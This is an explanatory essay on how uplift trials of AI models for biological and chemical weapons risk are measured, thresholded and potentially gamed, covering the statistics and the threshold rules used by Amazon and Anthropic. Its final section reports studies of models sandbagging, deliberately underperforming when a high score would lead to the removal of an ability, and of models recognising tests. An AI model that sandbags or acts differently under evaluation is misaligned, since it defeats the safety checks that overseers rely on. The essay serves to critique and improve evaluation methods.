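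Ratios of average marks are even harder to interpret. In the virology trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with AI earned 64% of the marks and those without earned 37%, a ratio of 1.7. Suppose 20 of every 100 marks were for basic points that everybody got right. Without those marks, the scores would be 44 and 17 out of 80, and the ratio would be 2.6, even though the protocols would be the same.

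A standardised difference doesn't depend on a pass mark, but it does depend on who takes part. A gain of five marks is half a standard deviation in a mixed group whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but a full standard deviation in a more uniform group whose scores have a standard deviation of 5. Unreliable scoring makes the standardised difference smaller. Gilbert points out that the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, sets a minimum reliability for tests but doesn't mention this shrinkage in its standards. At the current minimum of 0.60, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as 0.39.

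### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

A study can miss real uplift if its task is so hard that nearly everyone fails (a floor effect) or so easy that nearly everyone succeeds (a ceiling effect).

Both groups scored zero on one of the three programming exercises in Zhang and colleagues' study. About 15 people attempted each exercise. If seven of them had AI, and a third of all novices with AI could do the exercise, there would be a 6% chance that none of the seven succeeded. A zero from such a small group is weak evidence that the AI can't help. Even if nobody in a group of 75 succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 4%, which might be far too high for a dangerous capability.

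Ratios are especially unstable when success rates are close to zero. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio can't be calculated. In Active Site's laboratory trial, four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

Partial credit can reveal differences that a floor effect hides. In several of Zhang and colleagues' question sets, people had to select every correct statement from a list, and one wrong choice made the whole answer wrong. The researchers also counted how many choices each person would have had to add or remove to get the right answer. The AI group also did better on this measure, at every point the researchers checked.

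At the other end of the scale, a ceiling cuts off the highest scores. Suppose the top mark on a test is one standard deviation above the control group's average, and AI improves true performance by one standard deviation. About a sixth of the control group and half of the AI group would get full marks, and the average gain would appear as only 0.68 standard deviations. Researchers can help readers notice both problems by publishing the share of each group that scored zero and the share that got full marks.

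### Why individual gains are hard to measure

Cronbach and Furby (1970) concluded in *How We Should Measure "Change"* that individual gain scores, the differences between each person's two test scores, are "rarely useful", partly because luck on the first test distorts them. This matters for uplift studies in which the same people work with and without AI. Researchers may want to use gain scores to see who gained most, which could help them identify the kind of person a model makes most dangerous.

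Suppose everyone in a large group has a true score of 50, luck makes test results vary with a standard deviation of 10, and AI adds 10 to everyone's true score. The tenth who score lowest without AI would average about 32 on that test and 60 with AI, an apparent gain of 28. The tenth who score highest without AI would average about 68 on that test and 60 with AI, an apparent loss of 8. A researcher could wrongly conclude that AI helps weak participants and harms strong ones. Sorting people by a separate test taken beforehand avoids this error.

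Gains can also be much less reliable than the scores they come from. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the usual formula:

reliability of gain = (reliability of first score + reliability of second score − 2 × correlation) / (2 − 2 × correlation)

If both scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the correlation between them is 0.7, the gain has a reliability of only 0.33.

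In 1983, David Rogosa and John Willett disputed the claim that such scores are "always unreliable", which Willett's summary in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* calls a "standard myth". The reliability of gain scores depends heavily on whether people's true gains differ. If everyone gains the same amount, there are no real differences to detect, and even a perfect test would give a reliability that is near zero or undefined, as *Beyond classical metrics* explains. Williams and Zimmerman add in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that the usual formula assumes scores are equally spread on both tests, which is close to the worst case. People who know little about a subject often have similar scores at first and spread out after they get help, as novices with an AI system might. If the second set of scores were twice as spread out in the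 example above, the gain's reliability would rise from 0.33 to 0.55.

Uplift studies may have an advantage here, because Riedl and Weidmann found a correlation of only 0.34 between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI. If the tests of those two abilities each had a reliability of 0.8, the gain would have a reliability of about 0.73, but tests that reliable would need many tasks per person. With a reliability of 0.4 for each test, which is more realistic for a short study, the gain's reliability would be about 0.31.

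A study can estimate average uplift reliably even when its estimates of individual gains are unreliable. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and slow down if the word spells a different colour. The average slowdown replicates very consistently. An effect replicates best when it is similar for everyone, but that similarity makes it hard to rank people by the size of their slowdown.

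For randomised experiments, Cronbach and Furby recommended comparing the groups' final scores and using an earlier test only to adjust for differences in starting ability. If the earlier test correlates at 0.7 with the final score, this adjustment roughly halves the number of participants needed. At a correlation of 0.34, it reduces that number by only about 12%, and matching similar people before random assignment is probably better.

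### Choosing a figure for a risk decision

The percentage-point difference is the most direct guide to added harm, because it shows how many more attempts would succeed:

extra successes = number of attempts × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI)

If AI raises the success rate from 0.01% to 0.05%, the ratio is 5, but 1,000 attempts would produce only 0.4 extra successes on average. If it raises the rate from 20% to 30%, the ratio is 1.5, but the same number of attempts would produce 100 extra successes.

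The difference from a trial rarely applies directly to the real world, however, because obstacles the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, would shrink it. If those obstacles affect people with and without AI equally, the ratio of their success rates still holds, and an analyst can multiply it by an outside estimate of the real success rate without AI. For example, if specialists think that two in 1,000 real attempts would succeed without AI, and a trial finds that AI triples the success rate, AI would add four successes per 1,000 attempts. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of the specialists' estimate.

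The success rate with AI is the right figure for deciding whether people can now do something dangerous. If 60% of novices succeed with AI and 55% without it, a government would need to know about the 60%, even if a company deciding whether to release the model cared more about the extra 5 percentage points.

For every task, researchers should publish how many people in each group tried it and how many succeeded. Suppose a trial reports that 13 of 75 people succeeded with AI and 4 of 75 without it. Readers can work out that the difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 22, and that the risk ratio is 3.3, with an interval of about 1.1 to 9.5. Readers told only that people with AI were "more than three times as likely to succeed" would not know that the comparison depends on just four successes in the control group.

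## Deciding how much uplift is too much

A trial can show that AI raised novices' success rate by 12 percentage points, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough uplift for a company to act on. Exam boards make a similar decision when they choose a pass mark, a process called standard setting.

### How examiners choose a pass mark

The best-known method is named after William Angoff of the Educational Testing Service, who described it in 1971. An exam board assembles a panel of judges who know the subject and the work candidates will go on to do. The judges agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across all the judges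 is the recommended pass mark.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected score | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

This panel would recommend 2.5 out of 5, so candidates would need three correct answers. If Judge C had worked alone, two would have been enough. Real panels are larger and usually work in rounds. Between rounds, the judges discuss their differences and often see how actual candidates did on each question.

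People are not very good at these estimates. In 1998 James Impara and Barbara Plake asked 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each question of a science test. The predictions were not very accurate, especially for borderline pupils. A National Academy of Education panel had concluded in 1993 that the method was fundamentally flawed as NAEP used it, because it gave judges a nearly impossible task. Other specialists disagreed, and exam boards still use the method widely.

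Even perfect estimates wouldn't settle how good a borderline candidate ought to be. Gene Glass argued in 1978 that all pass marks were therefore arbitrary. James Popham replied that people can make a judgement carefully and for good reasons, even if they can't calculate the answer. A board that licenses surgeons may raise the panel's pass mark because it would rather fail a few competent candidates than pass an incompetent one. The board can use data to estimate how many mistakes of each kind a pass mark would cause, but it still has to decide which mistakes it can accept.

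### Describing a borderline AI system

A panel could set a risk threshold in much the same way. It would describe a borderline AI system, one that only just calls for stronger safeguards, and estimate how many novices would succeed at each task with its help. If novices did better with a real model than the panel estimated, the company would strengthen its safeguards.

Adding up the estimates would be a mistake if the tasks formed a chain in which every step was essential. An exam candidate can make up for a wrong answer with a right answer to another question, but an attacker who fails at one essential step fails altogether. Suppose novices succeed at three tasks 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. The average is 47%, but if success at one task is unrelated to success at the others, only 4% of novices would complete all three. The panel should therefore set its threshold for the whole chain.

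A harder problem is that nobody has seen what novices can do with a borderline AI system, whereas teachers have met many borderline pupils. Active Site's laboratory trial gives some idea of how wrong expectations can be. Hong and colleagues based its size on success rates they chose using pilot simulations.

| Task | Control group, assumed | Control group, actual | AI group, assumed | AI group, actual |
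|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumed rate for the control group was close for cell culture but far too high for the other two tasks. The experts and superforecasters came closer, predicting 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group for all three tasks, but their AI-group figure was about five times the actual rate.

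Errors like these could produce a dangerously high threshold. A panel that believed 12% of novices could finish unaided might set its threshold at 20%. It would then ignore a model that nearly tripled the success rate, from the real 6.6% to 18%. One remedy is to show the panel the control group's results, but not the AI group's, before it sets the threshold. The panel would know what novices can do unaided, but couldn't adjust the threshold to suit the model.

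### Amazon's rule

Amazon's trial of CBRN planning had an explicit rule for deciding whether uplift was large enough to matter. Gupta and colleagues divided the 527 participants into three groups within each of the four weapon domains. The control group wrote a plan using only the internet, and the treatment group could also use AI. A crossover group worked like the control group on the first day, then revised its plan with AI on the second. Experts who didn't know which plans involved AI scored each stage on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

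The team compared new plans written with and without AI, and compared the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones. To count as "material uplift", an improvement in a score had to meet two conditions in both comparisons:

- It had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of tests.
- It had to equal at least 10% of the scale's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10 or ten percentage points on an estimated probability.

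One score that met both conditions was enough to flag a domain, and only the radiological domain had one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Without it, a team that tested 20 unrelated scores would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm about a model that gives no uplift. Requiring a significant result in both comparisons also reduces false alarms. The table shows the effect of each requirement, assuming 20 scores, one-sided tests, unrelated results, and a real effect large enough for one uncorrected test to detect 80% of the time.

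| Requirement | False alarm on at least one of 20 scores | Detects a real effect on a given score |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, uncorrected | 64% | 80% |
| Both comparisons, uncorrected | 5% | 64% |
| One comparison, corrected | 5% | 37% |
| Both comparisons, corrected | 0.01% | 14% |

Either requirement alone would bring false alarms down to the usual 5%. Using both makes false alarms almost impossible, but the rule then misses six out of seven real effects of this size. Amazon's actual figures would be less extreme, because its scores were related to one another and a model that improves many scores has many chances to trigger the rule.

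The 10% condition causes more misses. If AI's true effect is exactly 10% of the range, the measured effect will fall below 10% by chance about half the time, however many people take part. If that is the true effect in both comparisons, both measurements will reach 10% only about a quarter of the time. The condition also treats every part of the scale alike. A rise in a plan's estimated chance of success from 1% to 10% would not count, but a rise from 50% to 60% would. Gupta and colleagues do not derive the 10% from any estimate of harm.

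Creating a plan and improving one are different abilities, so uplift in one comparison does not confirm uplift in the other, and requiring both is hard to justify. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions. A real attacker could also write the plan alone and use AI only to revise it. In the chemical domain, AI improved the operational side of existing plans by nearly the required amount, but the rule did not flag the domain. A safer rule would flag significant uplift in either comparison, with a statistical correction strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

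The comparison of revised plans is also weak because no group revised its plan without AI. The crossover group had four more hours and a fresh look at its own work, and people often improve on a second attempt without help. If this alone added 0.8 points to a score, AI would need to add only 0.2 to reach the required one point. Amazon could have separated the two effects by asking the control group, which had 42 to 47 people in each domain, to come back for a second day without AI.

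Amazon also set a standard for reliability, based on real plots. In a database of 387 chemical plots, about 55% had led to the use of a weapon. AI-assisted chemical plans would therefore meet the standard only if experts gave them, on average, at least a 55% chance of delivering the weapon. The experts' average estimate was 11%. Only three of 42 radiological plots had led to the use of a weapon, so the threshold for radiological plans was 7%, and the experts' average estimate was 23%. This standard makes a domain harder to flag if past attackers often succeeded in it, which is hard to justify as a measure of danger. It also doesn't compare the plans with ones written without AI, so it can't measure uplift.

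After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, retested it, and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The changes may well have worked, but the model might have passed the retest without them. A rule that misses many real effects is easy to pass, and a result that was high partly by chance will tend to be lower the next time.

### Anthropic's move from multiples to judgement

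In May 2025, Anthropic expressed its threshold for Claude Opus 4 as a multiple of the control group's score. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more (or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would create significant additional risk. The control group's plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 25% on average. Plans written with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and plans written with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Every participant made at least one critical error.

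The upper threshold was impossible to reach in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two groups' scores, a raw uplift of 0.8 was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Groups of eight to ten people were too small to show clearly whether the result fell below the lower threshold. Anthropic reported margins of 11 to 13 points around the average scores. If these were standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's multiple would run from about 1.8 to 3.6. If one control participant had scored 22 points lower, the multiple would have risen to 2.8. Although the figure was nominally on the safe side, Anthropic reasonably concluded that it was too close to the threshold to rule out the capability, and released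 Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic later tested people with more training, in part because it wanted to know whether its models could help people develop novel weapons. A trial of Claude Opus 4.5 with trained biologists gave a multiple of 1.97. For the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic replaced the multiple with an absolute standard. It would consider the result notable if participants with AI averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, any one of which would ruin the procedure. They averaged 4.3, so the result did not meet that standard.

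An absolute standard doesn't depend on how well a small control group does, but applying it to a group's average can hide the best performers. If three of 12 biologists had made no critical errors and the other nine had made five each, the average would have been 3.75. That would have missed the standard, even though a quarter of the participants had written a protocol without a critical error.

In a second trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at the best performer instead. Ten biologists each wrote a plan for a catastrophic scenario. A single plan would have been enough for concern if graders thought AI had substantially improved it and someone could credibly carry it out. No plan met both conditions. This rule suits a danger that depends on a few capable people, but it needs more than ten participants. If one biologist in 20 could produce such a plan with AI, there would still be a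 60% chance that none of the ten did.

In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported experts' ratings of the model's help, with a median of 2 out of 4 in biology, but gave no uplift multiple. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons because of weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

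All of these decisions involved judgement, including the choice of 2.8 and 1.8. But Anthropic fixed those numbers as standards, so outsiders could check the results against them. Outsiders have much less to check when a company weighs the evidence as a whole and then announces a conclusion.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. A small trial can easily fail to find a significant difference even when AI helps a lot. With 15 people in each group, a trial has at best about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. Several early uplift studies were about this small. Gupta and colleagues list a RAND exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, both of which found no significant uplift.

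OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4 led to a public argument about this. The study tested experts and students separately, on several measures and at several stages of planning. The experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy and 0.82 in completeness. After correcting for the number of comparisons, OpenAI found no significant effects and described the uplift as mild at most. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was inappropriate and hid a worrying result, because the gain in accuracy would have been significant without it.

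There are good reasons both to correct for the number of tests and to avoid a strict correction. A researcher who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on a model that provides no uplift has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so ignoring the number of tests would be careless. But a strict correction makes a study more likely to miss a real effect, which is especially worrying when the study is meant to give early warning. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when the measures are related, as accuracy and completeness are.

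Researchers can avoid most of this argument by naming one main outcome before the trial. Hong and colleagues did so, and they did not correct the results for individual tasks, reasoning that each task tested a distinct skill.

However, a single main outcome doesn't help if too few people achieve it. Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time.

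The trial was still more informative than its lack of significance suggests. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. That interval is consistent with AI having doubled novices' chance of success, but it makes an increase of 15 points very unlikely for those participants and models. METR's post on the trial gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find.

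### Ruling out a stated amount of uplift

A company that wants to show that its model provides little uplift should test that claim directly. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They conclude that two treatments are equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large. A full equivalence test rules out large differences in both directions, but risk assessors mainly need to rule out a large increase. Researchers can do that by checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval for the uplift lies below the margin.

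The number of people needed depends heavily on the margin. If AI makes no real difference, the formula is:

people per group = 2 × success rate × (1 − success rate) × 6.18 / margin²

The factor of 6.18 gives a one-sided 5% risk of wrongly ruling out uplift as large as the margin, and an 80% chance of ruling it out when there is no uplift. The table assumes that 6% of the control group succeeds, roughly as in Active Site's trial.

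| Uplift to rule out | Success rate this would mean with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 16% | 70 |
| 5 percentage points | 11% | 280 |
| 2 percentage points | 8% | 1,740 |

Active Site's groups of 76 and 77 were about large enough for a margin of 10 points, and the result rules out an increase of that size. It does not quite rule out an increase of 5 points. A margin of 2 points would require nearly 3,500 people, more than 20 times as many as Active Site recruited for its eight weeks of laboratory work.

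These figures are optimistic because they assume that AI doesn't help at all. If AI raised the success rate from 6% to 7%, ruling out a 2-point increase would take about 7,500 people per group, because the researchers would have to distinguish a 1-point increase from a 2-point one. For physical laboratory work, a company can realistically rule out large uplift but not small uplift. Whether that is enough depends on the margin, which is a cut score and takes the same kind of judgement to set as a pass mark. A 10-point margin would allow novices' success rate to more than double.

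Poor research also makes an equivalence test easier to pass. If participants barely use the AI, or if the control group secretly uses it too, the groups' results will look more alike and the company can more easily claim that the model adds little. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a new drug is as good as an old one, so they sometimes add a placebo group to check that the trial can detect a drug that works. An uplift study could add a group with a human tutor. If the tutor didn't raise the success rate either, the trial would be poor evidence that the AI can't help.

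### Weighing false alarms against misses

Significance levels and margins limit how often researchers make each kind of mistake, but they don't take account of how bad the mistakes are. Decision theory offers a simple rule that does. A false alarm means strengthening the safeguards when the model doesn't provide material uplift. A miss means leaving them unchanged when it does. If *p* is the probability of material uplift, the expected costs are:

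- strengthening the safeguards: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm
- leaving them unchanged: *p* × cost of a miss

Strengthening the safeguards is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Strengthen safeguards if the probability of material uplift exceeds |
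|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Active Site's results show how the rule can lead to a different decision from a significance test. The difference in the main outcome was far from statistically significant. But in a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a 78% probability that AI had improved novices' chance of completing the core tasks. They estimated a 1.32-fold increase, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. A curve fitted to that range gives a probability of about 7% that AI had at least doubled the success rate.

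If a company defined material uplift as a doubling, it should act on that 7% only if it thought a miss was more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The statistical model and the choice of a doubling are both open to question.

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 is consistent with this kind of reasoning. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling its stronger safeguards "a precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic did not publish a probability or a comparison of the downsides, so outsiders cannot check whether it would make the same decision about a slightly weaker model.

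One objection to the rule is that people disagree about how much harm a false alarm or a miss does, often by factors of a hundred or more. A false alarm can lose the company revenue, delay research and leave biologists' legitimate questions unanswered. The harm from a miss depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how many would succeed and how many others would die, and there is little evidence for any of these numbers. The company also bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss, so a company that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high.

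If someone considers a miss almost infinitely bad, the rule's threshold falls close to zero, and no affordable trial could bring the probability of material uplift below it. The rule would then always recommend stronger safeguards, so there would be no point in running the trial.

The rule is still useful when people disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because they can work backwards from a decision to the judgment behind it. A company that left its safeguards unchanged when the probability of material uplift was 7% would be treating a miss as less than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Regulators and the public could debate that number more easily than the company's statement that the risk is acceptable. The company could also report what it would decide across a wide range of these ratios. If it would do the same thing whether a miss was 20 or 2,000 times as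 bad, disagreement within that range wouldn't affect the decision.

Companies can also reduce the harm from false alarms and misses. In its post, METR argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, partly because testing them early reduces how often they block legitimate scientific questions. A false alarm then does less harm, which justifies acting at a lower probability. METR also points out that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial finds a problem, which limits a miss to a few months of extra risk. The company can't do this for a model that people have already downloaded, so it should act on weaker evidence of uplift if it plans to publish the model's weights.

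## How uplift studies can be gamed

Once measured uplift determines whether a company has to strengthen its safeguards, people have a reason to influence the measurement. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more weight a society puts on a number when it makes decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

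### Gains that a second test did not find

In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to their results on a new state test. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) compares those results with Kentucky's scores on NAEP, a national assessment with no rewards or penalties attached. The state legislature had required the new test to follow NAEP's framework, so pupils who had learned more should have improved on both. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, the gains in mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

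Specialists call this score inflation and check for it with a second test, called an audit test. Cheating is one cause, but Koretz concentrates on two others. In reallocation, teachers spend more time on topics the test covers and less on equally important topics it leaves out. In coaching, they teach pupils to exploit incidental features of the questions. Over five years, New York's eighth-grade test included 12 questions on one standard about percentages, and 11 of them followed one of two patterns. A pupil who learned to recognise the two patterns could answer nearly all the questions mechanically.

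If pupils don't try hard on a test like NAEP because it has no consequences for them, their low effort should affect every year about equally, so it would not hide an improvement (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*). A more hostile critique, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and objects that an early study took place in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The evidence has grown since then, though Kentucky now looks like an extreme case. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) report that between 2009 and 2024, American state tests overstated progress relative to NAEP by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Some of that gap may come from differences in what the tests cover.

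### When a low score is the good result

Schools want high test scores, but an AI developer may prefer a low uplift figure. If so, any design choice that makes uplift harder to detect works in the developer's favour.

| Design choice | How it can shrink measured uplift | What published evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Generous control condition | Control participants get help that most attackers lack | Some studies give the control group human experts or other software |
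| Weak elicitation | Participants get less from the AI than a practised user would | Two in five of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image |
| Tasks too hard or too easy | Nearly everyone fails, or nearly everyone succeeds | Fewer than 7% of either group completed Active Site's core tasks |
| Few participants | A real difference looks like chance | Anthropic's 2025 trial had groups of eight to ten |
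| Strict corrections | A real effect does not count | Amazon required a corrected result in two separate comparisons |
| Selective publication | Only the reassuring results come out | Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed |

No published evidence shows that a developer has deliberately designed an uplift study to produce a low figure. The right-hand column documents design choices but not the motives for them. Active Site had no model to release, yet its tasks were too hard for most participants. Amazon's strict rule still flagged one of its four weapon domains, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards even though the result of its small trial was on the safe side of the threshold. The researchers with unpublished studies gave commercial or security reasons for not publishing, which may well be genuine.

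A study could be gamed without anyone planning it. At each stage a research team has several defensible options, and a team that works for the developer may lean towards the convenient one. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 20% to 40%. The table shows how the chance that a trial finds a statistically significant difference changes as the team makes more of these choices.

| Choice, added to those above it | Control group | AI group | People per group | Chance of a significant result |
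|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair design | 20% | 40% | 100 | 89% |
| Control group may consult an expert | 28% | 40% | 100 | 44% |
| AI group gets little training | 28% | 34% | 100 | 15% |
| Smaller sample | 28% | 34% | 30 | 7% |
| Correction for ten outcomes | 28% | 34% | 30 | 1% |

If a company made all the choices in the table and then announced "no significant uplift", the result would reflect the study's design more than the model. Yet a reviewer could defend every row. An expert adviser is a legitimate comparison, most people have had little training in AI, small trials are cheaper, and ignoring the number of outcomes would be careless.

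Selective publication can have a similar effect even when every trial is sound. If the true uplift is 10 percentage points and each trial has a standard error of 7 points, the lowest of five results will average about 2 points. A company could run five trials and publish only the lowest result without falsifying anything.

There can also be an incentive to report a high uplift. A company might welcome a reputation for having a formidable model, and an outside group that campaigns about AI risk may find a large uplift easier to publicise than a small one. Readers should ask the same questions about a surprisingly high figure.

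### Moving the baseline

Most people who game a test try to change their final score, but when a decision depends on the difference between two scores, changing the first score works just as well.

Some American school districts have judged teachers partly on how much their pupils improve between an autumn test and a spring test. A poor result on the first test makes the later improvement look bigger, so teachers who give that test themselves have a reason to keep scores low. Campbell heard rumours in the 1970s that staff in special teaching programmes were giving pretests in a way that did this. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because a class that was badly prepared for a September test looks much like one that nobody encouraged.

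The evidence is better for athletes. Many take a computerised test of memory and reaction time before the season and again after a blow to the head. Doctors treat a large drop in score as a sign of concussion, so an athlete with a low first score can return to play sooner. In 2011 the American football player Peyton Manning said that he had tried to do badly on his first test, though he later said he had been joking. The psychologist Kristin Erdal asked 75 college athletes to do worse than their best without setting off the test's built-in checks, and only about 11% managed it.

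An uplift study uses the control group's score as its baseline, so a developer that wants a small difference would benefit from raising that score. The figures below are invented.

| Who might benefit | Honest scores | Honest difference | Distorted baseline | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher judged on pupils' growth | 40, then 60 | Gain of 20 | 30 | Gain of 30 |
| Athlete who wants to play | 80, then 65 | Fall of 15 | 68 | Fall of 3 |
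| Developer that wants low uplift | Control 20%, AI 40% | Uplift of 20 | 32% | Uplift of 8 |
| Researcher who wants high uplift | Control 20%, AI 40% | Uplift of 20 | 12% | Uplift of 28 |

The distortion looks larger when uplift is expressed as a ratio. In the last two rows, the risk ratio should be 2, but it falls to 1.25 when the control group's score is too high and rises to 3.3 when it is too low. The AI group's rate stays at 40%, so this kind of manipulation would not affect a threshold based on that rate alone.

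An athlete lowers their own baseline directly, but a developer would have to raise the control group's baseline through the study's design, by choosing unusually able participants or giving them unusually good tools. Control participants can also lower the baseline themselves, without planning to, by not trying.

### How much participants try

In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) measured how much effort affects test scores by paying high-school students in the United States and Shanghai to do well on a mathematics test. The 25-minute test had 25 questions from past rounds of PISA, an international comparison of 15-year-olds. Just before it began, students in the paid group received $25 in one-dollar bills, or a comparable sum in Chinese currency, and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The students had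 not known about the money in advance, so it could affect only how hard they tried during the test.

In a working paper based on the first 447 American and 280 Shanghai students, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) reported that payment raised American scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions, or just over a fifth of a standard deviation. In Shanghai the gain was about a quarter of a question and not statistically significant. The published study, which added more students in Shanghai, found the same pattern. Payment probably made little difference in Shanghai because the students there were already trying hard.

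Most of the American improvement came late in the test. Unpaid students left many of the later questions blank, and payment raised the share they attempted in the second half by about 10 percentage points. Paid students also got more of their attempted answers right, so they were not just guessing more. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that a similar gain on the real PISA in 2012 would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in mathematics. The estimate assumes that other countries' scores stay the same, although students there might also try harder for money. Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, told The Hechinger Report he disagreed that a lack of payment distorts international comparisons.

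The weakest American students attempted more questions when paid but scored hardly any better, presumably because they did not know the mathematics. Novices working without AI may also lack the knowledge they need, so paying for success could raise the AI group's score more than the control group's. But it could raise the control group's score more if people without AI had been slacking because they resented missing out. In that case, an unpaid trial would overstate the uplift.

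Researchers can look for signs of low effort in the records. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure for computerised tests that relies on response times. Someone who answers a long question in two seconds cannot have read it, so the computer counts the answer as a rapid guess. The measure is the share of questions on which a person took long enough to make a real attempt:

response-time effort = questions with a real attempt / all questions

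A person who guesses rapidly on 5 of 25 questions scores 0.8. Researchers often set aside results below 0.9.

Removing rapid guessers is risky in an uplift study. Gneezy and colleagues point out that people may guess rapidly because they can't answer, so removing them excludes some of the least able participants and can bias the comparison, just as removing rule-breakers can. The time limits may also not work the same way in both groups, since a participant can paste a question into a chatbot without reading it. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report how the result changes without the rapid guessers. For laboratory work, attendance and the number of attempts are more useful signs of effort than response times.

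Money can raise participants' effort, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat, a trade-off that Paskov and colleagues call fundamental. Suppose a bonus for success raises the true uplift from 15 to 20 percentage points because people use the AI more persistently, but also raises the share of controls who secretly use AI from 5% to 25%. The measured uplift would rise only from about 14 points to 15, and the researchers would conclude that motivation hardly matters. A bonus for success makes sense only where the team can keep the control group away from AI, as Active Site largely did with its supplied devices and firewalls. Elsewhere, paying for attendance and completed attempts would give participants less reason to cheat, though it would not reproduce an attacker's wish to succeed.

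### When the AI system underperforms

A model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. This would directly lower the AI group's score, and careful handling of the human participants would not correct it.

In December 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that several models did worse on a test when they had information suggesting that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability being tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on multiplication problems fell from 99% to 34%. Apollo designed the scenario to see whether a model would do this at all, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary evaluations.

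A model might also behave differently because it suspects a test. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated behaviour tests. Such remarks are not sandbagging, but they make a good result harder to interpret, because the model may act differently when it doesn't suspect a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and more capable models will probably get better at recognising tests.

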